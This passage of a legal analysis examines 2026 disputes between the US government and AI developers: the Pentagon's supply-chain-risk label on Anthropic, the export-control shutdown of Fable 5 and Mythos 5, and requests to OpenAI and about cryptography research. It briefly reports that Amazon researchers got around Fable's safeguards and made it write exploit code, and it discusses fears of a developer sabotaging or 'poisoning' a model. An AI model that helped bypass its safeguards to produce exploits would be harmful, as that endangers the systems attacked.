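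The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin pointed out that the two restrictions had been in place for two years without causing a security concern, and that nobody had raised a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the papers, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Officials later discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model. It is hard to see why they would negotiate a deal or discuss working together if they really thought the company might sabotage the military.

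Lin also relied, less convincingly, on a concession in the government's briefs. The government's lawyers had written that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever its contract said, and she inferred that the company would have received the label even if it had accepted the Pentagon's term. But Hegseth had told Anthropic in February that it could avoid the label by accepting, and a legal argument written months later is weak evidence of what he would have done.

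### Contracts, security and trust

The government argued that this was a contract dispute and involved no speech. Lin rejected that argument because people can discuss public questions while negotiating a contract. She cited *Janus v. AFSCME* (2018), in which the Supreme Court treated a union's bargaining with a state over pay and benefits as speech on a matter of great public concern. She also cited *Vullo*, in which the Court refused to treat the NRA's insurance arrangements as mere business conduct.

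Her answer works for Anthropic because the company explained its refusal, privately and in public. A developer that declined to sign without explanation would have a weaker retaliation claim, unless it could show that the refusal was itself expressive. It might be able to show this if officials had demanded a change in what its model says about politics. A developer that expects to be punished may therefore improve its legal position by objecting publicly, although this may also make the officials angrier.

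The government then asked for the extra freedom it has as an employer or customer. Courts let it restrict its employees' and contractors' speech more than ordinary citizens', weighing its interest in running its operations against the employee's or contractor's right to speak. Lin thought this balancing test didn't apply, because the government had done far more than end a contract. A customer can stop buying from a supplier, but it normally can't order the supplier's other customers to stop too. She found that Anthropic would win even if the test did apply, because the ban covered agencies with no security role and so went well beyond any military need.

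The government asked the court to defer to its judgment on national security. Lin accepted that judges owe officials considerable deference but held that judges must still examine the officials' reasons. Earlier in 2026, the Ninth Circuit had rejected a retaliation claim by federal employee unions over an executive order. Talking points released with that order contained hostile remarks, but the order itself did not, and it had a legitimate security basis. Lin distinguished that case because Trump and Hegseth had put their hostility into the orders themselves. When she asked the government's lawyer whether officials could cancel a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, he would not answer yes or no.

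The government's best argument was about trust. Nobody can fully inspect how a model like Claude reaches its answers, so a military buyer has to rely partly on the people who trained it. Michael feared that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation if it thought the military had crossed one of its limits. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin had underestimated the uncertainty a military faces when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

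Anthropic answered Michael's fear with evidence that the government did not rebut. Once the Pentagon installs a Claude model on its systems, Anthropic can't see the military's prompts, change the model or shut it off. Any replacement model must first pass tests by the Pentagon and its cloud providers. By the summer, the government had stopped arguing that Anthropic might interfere during an operation and argued instead that it might deliver a "poisoned" model in the future. Lin noted that many suppliers could try that. In her view, Anthropic differed only in having asked questions and publicly defended its terms.

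She was right that this evidence was far too thin to suggest sabotage. A military can still sensibly consider trust when it buys software, and a general might reasonably prefer a supplier that never argues about how he uses it. That would justify hiring a competitor, which Amodei had offered to help with, but not ordering the whole government and every military contractor to drop Anthropic.

### Notice, statutes and the claim Anthropic lost

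Lin also found that the government had violated the Fifth Amendment, which requires fair procedures before officials take away someone's liberty or property. Damage to a reputation usually triggers this requirement only if the government also removes a legal right, a rule lawyers call the "stigma-plus" test. In *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled that a police chief should have given a woman a chance to respond before he posted notices in liquor stores forbidding sales to her because of her drinking.

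Anthropic met the test because the government had publicly labeled it a danger and taken away its right to compete for federal work. The company learned the factual basis for the label only after it sued. Lin thought earlier notice could have changed the result, since Anthropic could have explained that it had no way to switch Claude off. The government also had not shown that it lacked time to ask, since its own plan let the Pentagon keep using Claude for up to six months.

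The label also violated the 2010 statute. Lin read the law as aimed at secret acts, such as hiding malicious code in a product, and thought it did not cover a supplier that argues openly about its contract. The statute requires the secretary to tell Congress which milder measures he considered, but Hegseth's letters did not discuss any. The Pentagon's rules required its under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk. Michael did so instead, while negotiating with Anthropic, and finished one business day after Hegseth announced the outcome. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to bar military contractors from doing any business with the company.

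Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had violated the separation of powers by ordering every agency to stop using its technology, because Anthropic had not shown that he clearly lacked the power to give the order. Anthropic had mentioned some procurement statutes only in passing, and the Supreme Court has held that a president who exceeds a statute doesn't automatically violate the Constitution. The loss made little practical difference, because Lin had already found that agencies could not carry out the order as a punishment for speech. She also ruled for several agencies that had done nothing to carry out the orders.

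### The D.C. Circuit disagrees

Anthropic did worse in its other case. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the label under the 2018 law while it considered the challenge. In weighing the possible harm to each side, the judges described Anthropic's as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company," according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25, the court upheld the label by two votes to one.

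Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's First Amendment reasoning. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected and that the label was serious enough to count as punishment, but he did not think the advocacy had caused the label. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the Pentagon had still given it a large contract. The Pentagon kept negotiating even after Amodei's January essay and acted only when Anthropic finally refused the term. Katsas conceded that Hegseth's post contained "pungent statements" but thought it was mainly about that refusal. Because he found no causal link, the government did not have to prove that it would have acted the same way without the speech.

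In *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks*, Calvert (2026) wrote that Anthropic claimed it was punished for "publicly expressing—and sticking to" its views. Katsas thought the Pentagon had punished the company only for sticking to them, while Lin thought the public expression mattered at least as much.

Katsas reasoned that Anthropic's advocacy could not have caused the punishment, because it had gone unpunished for years. Lin used the same logic to conclude that the restrictions alone could not have caused it, since they had been in place for two years without punishment. Katsas better explains the February 24 ultimatum, because Hegseth offered to withhold the label if Anthropic accepted the term, and he did not ask Amodei to stop giving interviews. Lin better explains what happened three days later, because a failed negotiation can explain why the Pentagon dropped a supplier but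 not why Hegseth tried to stop a boot maker from using Claude.

The rulings are partly compatible because the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, not the president's order or the wider boycott. But Hegseth applied both labels on the same day in the same dispute, and the courts disagree about his motive.

Katsas and Lin also disagree about what a supply-chain risk is. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Katsas relied partly on the fact that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and noted that these refusals had sometimes stopped government users. Lin had examined one such incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and found it minor. The CDC had been using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic had worked with the government to fix the problem. Katsas also cited a dispute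 over whether the company's terms covered an ongoing overseas military operation. Lin noted that Amodei had confirmed, before the government acted, that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in that operation.

The 2018 law is broader than the 2010 one because it refers to "any person" and includes the word "manipulate." That explains some of the difference. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) still criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own statements suggest it had other threats in mind. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what could get them excluded. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the statute did not authorize the label, so she did not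 reach the First Amendment question.

The majority also rejected the due-process claim, holding that the Pentagon had notified Anthropic promptly and then given it a fair chance to respond. The 2018 law normally requires notice before a decision but lets officials delay it for urgent national security reasons.

On October 13, Anthropic petitioned the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, considered a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. The court had not yet decided on the request when he wrote on November 20. Unless the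 full court or the Supreme Court steps in, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its supply chain under the 2018 law.

The government had appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit. When she ruled in August, that appeal was on hold at both sides' request until the D.C. Circuit decided its case. A final judgment normally replaces a preliminary injunction, so the more important question for the Ninth Circuit would be whether her August ruling was correct.

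### If the dispute were about a dangerous model

Lin did not require the Pentagon to buy Claude, and even Anthropic accepted that the military could choose another supplier. Neither court decided what officials may do to a developer that rejects a safety warning. Hegseth wanted fewer restrictions on how the military used a model, while an official worried about hospital software would want more.

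The retaliation test would still apply to the developer that lost its hotline contract after criticizing the agency. If the hotline had been giving callers wrong answers for months, the department could probably show that it would have canceled the contract anyway. If the hotline worked well and the department had complained about the blog post in an email, the developer would have a strong case.

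A penalty connected to the danger is harder to challenge. A government hospital that stops using the model because its developer won't fix the flaw is reacting to the flaw, even if the developer has also criticized the agency. Under Katsas's reasoning, officials could go further, as long as they acted because the developer refused and not because it complained. Careful officials would then mention only the refusal in their emails, and a developer would struggle to prove another motive.

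The D.C. Circuit's view of safeguards also creates conflicting pressures on developers. One agency may ask a developer to train its model to refuse more requests, while the Pentagon treats control over refusals as a reason to exclude the company. The developer could reduce the conflict by supplying a separate military version, as Anthropic did, but it would still have to decide which refusals to keep.

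Anthropic's experience also affects how developers interpret later requests. By the time of the June 2026 export-control order, a judge could consider the government's treatment of the company as context. An official who says "we would prefer that you wait" may mean only that, but the company's lawyers will interpret the request in light of what happened in February.

### Investigations as punishment

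Officials can also retaliate by opening an investigation, which can cost a company a lot of money even if it ends without charges. In November 2023, Media Matters, a liberal watchdog group, reported that Elon Musk's platform X had shown large companies' advertisements next to pro-Nazi posts. Several advertisers left, and Texas's attorney general, Ken Paxton, opened a consumer-protection investigation and demanded the group's documents. In *Media Matters v. Paxton* (2025), the D.C. Circuit upheld an order blocking his demand, finding that the group was likely to prove retaliation.

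The Federal Trade Commission sent Media Matters its own demand in May 2025, as part of an inquiry into whether advertisers had organized illegal boycotts. The group sued again. In August, Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked the demand in *Media Matters v. FTC*, citing hostile remarks by the commission's chairman and his staff and evidence that the group had avoided some stories since receiving it. The commission had argued that Media Matters did not need to sue, because the demand had no force until a court enforced it. Sooknanan disagreed because the group was already losing time, money and sources. Her ruling and the one against Paxton were both preliminary and found only that retaliation was likely.

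Andrew Bailey's demand for AI developers' internal documents, after their chatbots ranked the presidents, raises similar concerns. Having to search years of training records could harm a developer even without a lawsuit.

An investigation of a dangerous model would be harder to challenge, because the government would often have a legitimate reason to begin one. In *Hartman v. Moore* (2006), a businessman who sold mail-reading machines had lobbied against the Postal Service's plans, and postal inspectors then pushed for his prosecution. He was acquitted, but the Supreme Court held that he could not win a retaliation suit without proving that there had been no probable cause to charge him. It is less clear how far that rule extends to demands for documents. Even without the rule, an agency that had reproduced the attack on hospital software could cite its test results as a reason to ask for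 the developer's records. The developer would have a better argument if the agency also asked for executives' emails about the blog post.

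## Three requests to hold back AI work in 2026

Real disputes are harder to judge than the invented hospital warning, because officials and companies often disagree about who asked for what. In June 2026, the government ordered Anthropic to restrict two models that people were already using. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of a new model at the government's request. In early December, the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and helps protect American ones, had asked both companies to pause their research on cryptography.

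### How Fable 5 went offline

Anthropic released Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, on June 9. A source close to Anthropic said the company had told officials the date several times and they had not objected, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The White House said officials had threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks before the release, after learning that a foreign organization with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). The source close to Anthropic said the company had cut off that customer, a telecommunications firm, without any such threat.

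Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon told Anthropic about the problem. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it during a White House call about something else, and officials referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not just Anthropic's.

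At least five other companies called officials. It is unclear whether Amazon ran its tests on its own initiative. Fortune (2026) noted a Politico report that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

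Accounts of Friday, June 12, differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours that morning trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or remove the model, and that "Dario refused," according to the Miami Herald. But a source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and mentioned only a "national security threat." The source close to the company denied that Anthropic had refused to resolve the issue.

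Neither side disputes that officials wanted action that day, or that Anthropic told them the jailbreak was minor because other models could do the same things. An engineer might say this to explain a technical finding, and an official might hear it as a refusal. If Anthropic did refuse, that would help explain why the government escalated, but it wouldn't settle whether the 90-minute deadline was a threat. If officials had already threatened export controls in May or early June, as the White House says, any reasonable company would have expected a penalty for missing the deadline.

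At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a license before letting any foreign national use either model, under threat of criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic complained that the letter did not explain the danger, and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. According to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Amodei phoned Lutnick that night after realizing that he would have to take the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. Both models were offline by 10 p.m.

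### How strong was the case for acting?

Officials had good reason to worry about Mythos, which could find flaws that human experts had missed for decades and combine them into a complete attack without help. According to Fortune, Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak that Amazon found. If that was true, discussion gave the attackers more time, and a detailed letter might have revealed how officials knew. A White House official told Axios that "our hands were tied," and Congress had not passed a law for recalling a dangerous model.

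The evidence about the jailbreak itself was much weaker. In Anthropic's tests, several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could reproduce the demonstration of how to exploit one. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions ordinary defenders would ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

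Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but anyone with access to the other models could check its claim. The company also says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the Commerce Department, found both its old and its new safeguards extraordinarily strong. But a US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA had rejected Anthropic's first changes in June as inadequate. Unless the suspicion about the Chinese-linked group was well founded, the evidence supports asking for a quick fix much better than it supports a worldwide shutdown.

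### The export-control letter

Before the letter became public, Just Security expected Commerce to rely on its power over exports linked to weapons of mass destruction. The letter, which Bloomberg published on June 16, cited two other grounds. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains both. A section of the Export Control Reform Act lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets Commerce privately tell a company that it needs a license because an export might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The regulation fits the fear of Chinese hackers reasonably well, but the letter also covered Canadians, Germans and Anthropic's own foreign employees in California.

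Using a chatbot probably doesn't count as an export, either. If an American company gives a Chinese engineer the blueprints for a controlled machine, the law treats this as an export to China even if both are in Ohio. But Fable's users never receive the model. They type a question, and Anthropic's servers send back an answer. Commerce advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software over the internet is not an export, and those opinions were still on its website in June. In January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if Commerce already had that power.

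In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless, an export lawyer, put the government's case that export controls have always covered software and intangible technology, and that an advanced model is the sort of dual-use product they exist for. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, argued more specifically that an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon might qualify as technology, because the regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* replied that the letter restricted the models as a whole and did not mention particular answers.

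Commerce might also argue that foreigners could copy the model by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers, which Anthropic has accused foreign companies of doing. But the export rules don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein thought the legal framework was at least plausible, unlike the government's earlier attempt to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The challengers still have the better reading, mainly because the government's reading contradicts what Commerce had told companies for years.

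### Challenging the order

A good argument about the statute might not be enough to win, because Congress exempted decisions under the export-control law from the Administrative Procedure Act, which people normally use to challenge federal agencies. A company instead has to show that Commerce violated the Constitution or went so clearly beyond its powers that a court must step in anyway. In 2025 the Supreme Court compared the second kind of claim to a "Hail Mary pass."

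One of Anthropic's customers, Legion LegalTech, sued the US government on June 23. Legion is an American company with employees in Canada, and it had built its product on Fable 5. It argued that the directive exceeded the government's authority under several statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It also argued that Fable's answers were "informational materials," which Congress has protected from some trade sanctions so that Americans can exchange ideas with foreigners. Legion dropped the case once access returned, so no judge ruled on its arguments.

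Anthropic would also have had a due process argument, since it received no written evidence and had no hearing before it lost the right to sell its main products to most of the world. The government's best answer is that officials can act before a hearing in an emergency. In 1908 the Supreme Court let Chicago's health inspectors destroy spoiled poultry without a hearing, because the owner could sue afterward. A jailbreak that attackers are already using might also justify acting before a hearing, but the company would still need a real chance to contest the order soon afterward. Anthropic instead got meetings where it had to persuade the same officials who had issued the order. Kessler confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the letter, and said that no such review was required.

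The First Amendment argument depends on whether withdrawing a model is a prior restraint. Requiring a company to get a license before offering its model resembles the old systems that required printers to get official permission to publish. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly and, if they wanted to ban a film, to go to court themselves and prove their case. Lutnick's letter provided for none of this. In the Pentagon Papers case (1971), the Court would not let the government stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War, even though officials said it would harm national security. If a judge applied those decisions to Fable, the order would almost certainly fail, because it stopped people from getting help even with essays and recipes on the grounds that a few of them might ask about hacking.

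The government would answer that it had recalled a faulty tool, as it might recall a car with bad brakes. It would say it objected to what attackers could do with the model, not to the opinions in its answers. The Third Circuit's ruling on purely functional code would help the government. So would the letter's focus on foreigners, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organizations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. But foreigners living in the United States do have those rights, and Americans, who also lost access to Fable, have a right to receive information under *Lamont*, the case about communist propaganda in the mail.

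A court would probably apply intermediate scrutiny, as the Second Circuit did for the DVD program in *Corley*, instead of treating the model like a newspaper. The order would still be hard to defend, because it blocked far more than the dangerous use. The government could reply that a shutdown was the only protection available on June 12, because Anthropic had not yet built the new filter. That is a fair defense of a pause of a few days, but it would have become harder to accept each week, especially once Anthropic showed that its rivals' models could do the same things.

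Lutnick's remark about the goal creates a separate problem, because export law gives Commerce no general power to decide what Americans at home may use. If officials used a rule about foreigners because they knew it would force Anthropic to shut out everyone, they used a real power to get a result it doesn't cover. On Lakier's evasion reading of *Vullo*, this would be strong evidence of coercion, provided the First Amendment protects at least some of what Fable's users lost. The force reading leads to the same result, since few companies would risk criminal penalties.

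Anthropic might have claimed retaliation as well. An administration official told Axios that the company had "screwed us," and Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Reason wrote that the order looked like payback for the February dispute with the Pentagon. The White House said the two were unrelated. Officials also resented a blog post in which Anthropic dismissed Amazon's report, but the company published the post after receiving the letter, so it can't have caused the order. At most, it could help explain why the controls lasted as long as they did.

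### The terms of the return

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, and several agencies reviewed their changes. On June 26 Lutnick exempted a list of "trusted partners" from the license requirement for Mythos 5. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies got access, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on June 30.

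The June 30 letter recorded Anthropic's promises to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to reinstate the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that the letter set no criteria for reinstating it and gave Anthropic no right to a hearing or an appeal. The law firm represented Legion, but its description of the letter doesn't depend on its view of the lawsuit.

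While the directive was in force, the government was clearly responsible for the shutdown. Its responsibility for the new filter is less clear. Anthropic designed the filter, and a developer has good reason to block a known jailbreak. But agencies had rejected the company's earlier changes, and it could not sell the model until they were satisfied. If the filter blocks a programmer's harmless debugging request, the programmer could argue that the government compelled the refusal.

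As in *Carlin*, that argument should weaken over time if Anthropic keeps the filter for its own reasons. But Commerce can restore the controls, so some threat remains. The promise to report malicious activity has the same weakness. If Anthropic searches users' chats partly to keep its license-free status, a defendant can argue more strongly that it searched on the government's behalf.

### GPT-5.6 and the example next door

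In late June, less than two weeks after the Anthropic directive, two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source said officials made the request because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities and the administration was still building its system for testing such models.

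OpenAI agreed and described the arrangement as voluntary. The company said it shared customers' names with the government, which gave feedback (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. In July, Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* reported that the government had given the company a green light for a general release. A White House official objected to that description, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies."

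This appears to have been an ordinary request. Nobody has reported a threat, and neither White House office can issue an export-control letter. OpenAI had been discussing the release with officials since before Anthropic's models went offline, so it didn't start cooperating out of fear of the same treatment. It also hoped agreeing would bring a broad release sooner.

OpenAI's lawyers would still have noticed what had just happened to Anthropic, its main competitor. A person familiar with the Anthropic case had predicted that companies would "not screw with the White House." Lutnick, who had signed the letter to Anthropic, discussed GPT-5.6 with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved it. The day after Anthropic's shutdown, an official had told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through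 the administration. Less than two weeks later, officials gave OpenAI the same reason.

The government could object that this reasoning would prevent it from asking for anything after enforcing a law. A health inspector who closes a restaurant because of rats can still ask the restaurant next door to check its kitchen. But the second restaurant can read the health code to find out whether it has a problem, while OpenAI had no published rule to consult. It knew only that Commerce had shut down a model of similar ability after a disputed finding, under a law that may not apply to chatbots. A company in that position can protect itself only by keeping officials happy.

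A court could therefore find that a reasonable developer would have heard a threat, which should be enough for a lawsuit to survive an early motion to dismiss. Winning at trial would be harder. The plaintiff would need evidence that officials meant to use Anthropic as an example, and OpenAI's own statements would help the government. Kessler supplied some useful evidence in July when he was asked how the government could get the next developer to cooperate voluntarily. He said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models." OpenAI could not have relied on that remark in June, but the next developer to receive a polite request will remember it.

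If the request was coercive, its informality wouldn't make it constitutional. *Bantam Books* treated Rhode Island's notices as a form of prior restraint even though the commission never banned a book. But the speech claim would be modest, because officials wanted a delay of a few weeks and were worried about hacking, not opinions. Volokh's example of officials asking newspaper editors to hold a dangerous story is similar, except that those officials admit they can't force the paper to comply. The White House eventually made much the same admission to OpenAI through the press, but it would have helped much more in the original request.

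The White House's denial that it approved customers also matters for state action, which depends on whether officials could strike a customer from the list. OpenAI described feedback on names, but Roytburg and Nolan also reported that customers had to be "cleared." A rejected customer would have had nowhere to appeal, because the White House says there was no approval to grant or refuse. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called this an "informal" licensing system with no consistent rules.

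The government's defense is stronger here than it was for Fable. The president's June executive order ruled out mandatory licensing, so a request was the only legitimate tool. Officials wanted to test a powerful model before criminals could use it, and the preview let some customers start work in the meantime. OpenAI was still testing the model and planned two more weeks of human attacks on the safeguards before general release. Its early tests suggested limited danger, since the model had found the beginnings of attacks on two web browsers but hadn't produced a working one. It was reasonable to ask for a short delay to check that result.

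The OpenAI episode also weakens the theory that the June directive was only a grudge against Anthropic, because officials soon worried about a competitor's model for the same reason. But it doesn't disprove the theory, since OpenAI got a request and a preview, while Anthropic got a deadline measured in minutes.

### The cryptography request

According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), the third episode began with Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google, which had been telling the NSA and CAISI since the summer that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken the encryption that protects the internet, but they thought they might be able to with enough computing power.

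On December 3 the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause this research and to limit any further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency (summarized in Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei reported separately that the administration had asked for a pause, partly because intelligence officials feared that China would steal the results. He could not establish whether every company had agreed. On December 8 the NSA disputed the reports and said it wasn't slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). Reports from two news organizations with their own sources are good evidence that some such conversation took place, but its exact wording, which matters a great deal legally, is unknown.

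In a joint statement of December 5, published by Anthropic (2026), the companies confirmed that researchers at both had found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography. They had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods and had consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when." They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. They did not mention a request or announce a pause in the statement, and they defended the research, arguing that early discovery gives defenders time to act and that slowing legitimate work would not stop adversaries.

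A request like this raises a stronger speech claim than a request to delay a product. When OpenAI held back GPT-5.6, nobody could say what its future users would have written or read, and much of what they wanted was practical help. A cryptographer who has found a weakness, by contrast, has something specific to tell other cryptographers. The Supreme Court wrote in *Sorrell* that creating and sharing information is speech, and a mathematical proof is a much clearer example than the pharmacy records in that case. It makes little difference that an AI model found the proof, because the researchers would still be choosing to publish and explain it.

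The NSA was involved in a similar dispute in 1977, when one of its employees, Joseph Meyer, warned an engineers' association that its members might violate arms-export rules by publishing research on cryptography. The NSA said he had acted on his own, and the researchers presented their work anyway. In 1978 Justice Department lawyers advised President Jimmy Carter's science adviser that the rules were unconstitutional insofar as they required scientists to get a license before sharing cryptographic ideas. The Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein* opinion, since withdrawn, reached a similar conclusion about source code two decades later.

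A pause on research alone is harder to classify, because courts have never clearly recognized a general First Amendment right to do research. Running a model for a month on thousands of chips looks more like conduct than speech, and the government could certainly forbid anyone from breaking into a bank's messages. But the NSA's reported concern was what the researchers might learn and who else might find out. Stopping people from discovering an idea so that they can't share it comes very close to restricting the idea. Limiting the work to a small team would also have kept those scientists from discussing it with their colleagues.

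This episode gives the government a better reason for secrecy than the other two. A company can put a filter on a chatbot the day after a jailbreak becomes public, but nobody can take back a published method for breaking encryption, and replacing the encryption takes years. Anthropic and OpenAI, which had more warning than almost anyone, don't expect to finish moving their own systems to safer cryptography until the first half of 2027. The closest secrecy statute covers patent applications, so it wouldn't apply to a mathematician who only wants to publish a paper. Even under the Pentagon Papers decision, a judge might block the publication of working instructions for reading the world's bank transfers, but would be much less likely to stop researchers from telling the public which systems to replace.

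The government's public statements leave some doubt about how urgent the danger was. On December 2 the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat," but a joint notice it issued with two other agencies that day found no immediate and widespread one, as The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) pointed out. Both can be true if the danger is serious but some way off, though a distant danger is a weaker reason to silence anyone now. The NSA's public call for everyone to switch quickly to safer encryption is good evidence against any suspicion that it wanted to keep the weaknesses for its own foreign intelligence work.

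A request from the NSA could be coercive even though the agency doesn't license or fine AI companies. Fable 5 couldn't come back until the NSA and other agencies were satisfied, and the NSA had pushed for emergency export controls even before the launch, according to a Washington Post report cited by Herrera and Nolan. VandeHei adds that the agency sometimes slows unreleased models, which he compares to a secret regulatory regime. A developer waiting for the NSA's opinion on its next model would find it hard to ignore the agency's request about something else.

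The joint statement suggests that the companies didn't feel they had to obey. They publicly defended the work they had reportedly been asked to stop, and the White House promoted their statement. This evidence is useful but not conclusive, because they wrote the statement after consulting the government about what to reveal. Even so, they probably decided for themselves to keep the methods secret. Security researchers often hold back the details of a flaw until people have had time to fix it, and asking the NSA's advice about this resembles the platforms' questions to the CDC. This conclusion would change if an official had removed the name of an affected system that the companies wanted to publish.

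### The three episodes compared

The table uses the accounts above, including the disputed ones. The alternatives are steps that would have restricted less speech, and the companies eventually took some of them.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 | Cryptography research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Export-control letter from Commerce, on doubtful legal grounds | None claimed; officials called cooperation voluntary | None reported |
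| Wording | Fix or remove the model, reportedly within 90 minutes; then an order with criminal penalties | A request to begin with approved partners | A reported request to pause and use a small team; the NSA disputes the reports |
| Reasons given | A jailbreak and national security, with no specifics in the letter | "Mythos-like" hacking ability and an unfinished testing system | Fast progress toward breaking encryption; fear of theft by China |
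| Alternatives | A filter for the reported technique; a short pause with a prompt hearing | Government testing before launch, with written notice that OpenAI could refuse | Tighter security and unpublished methods, with a public warning about affected systems |
| Outcome | Both models offline worldwide; controls lifted after 18 days, with conditions | Limited preview in June and general release in July | Restricted access and unpublished methods, but no announced pause |

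## Who can sue, and what they must prove

None of these three episodes produced a court ruling, since Legion dropped its lawsuit over Fable 5 before a judge could decide it.

The company that receives a threat is in the best position to sue, but it often has little reason to. Giving in may do it little harm, while a lawsuit could take years and antagonize officials who issue export licenses and award contracts. Anthropic did sue the Pentagon, but by then the government's orders threatened billions of dollars in revenue. Users may lose more from a quiet change to a model, but they may never learn that an official asked for it. Lakier expects that many cases of even strongly coercive pressure will never reach a court, because the incentives that make companies give in also discourage them from suing.

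### One official, one platform, one restriction

A user who sues over suspected official pressure must overcome *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024). Sperry (2024) concluded in *What Does Murthy v Missouri Mean for Online Speech?* that the decision made it much harder to challenge "backdoor censorship."

Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users asked for a court order to stop federal officials from pressing platforms to suppress posts about Covid and elections. Three of the users were doctors who questioned lockdowns and vaccine mandates. The other two were Jim Hoft, who ran a news website called the Gateway Pundit, and Jill Hines, who helped lead a Louisiana group that opposed mask and vaccine mandates. The Fifth Circuit had ruled for them, but the Supreme Court held 6–3 that none of them had standing. It therefore did not decide whether the officials had broken the law.

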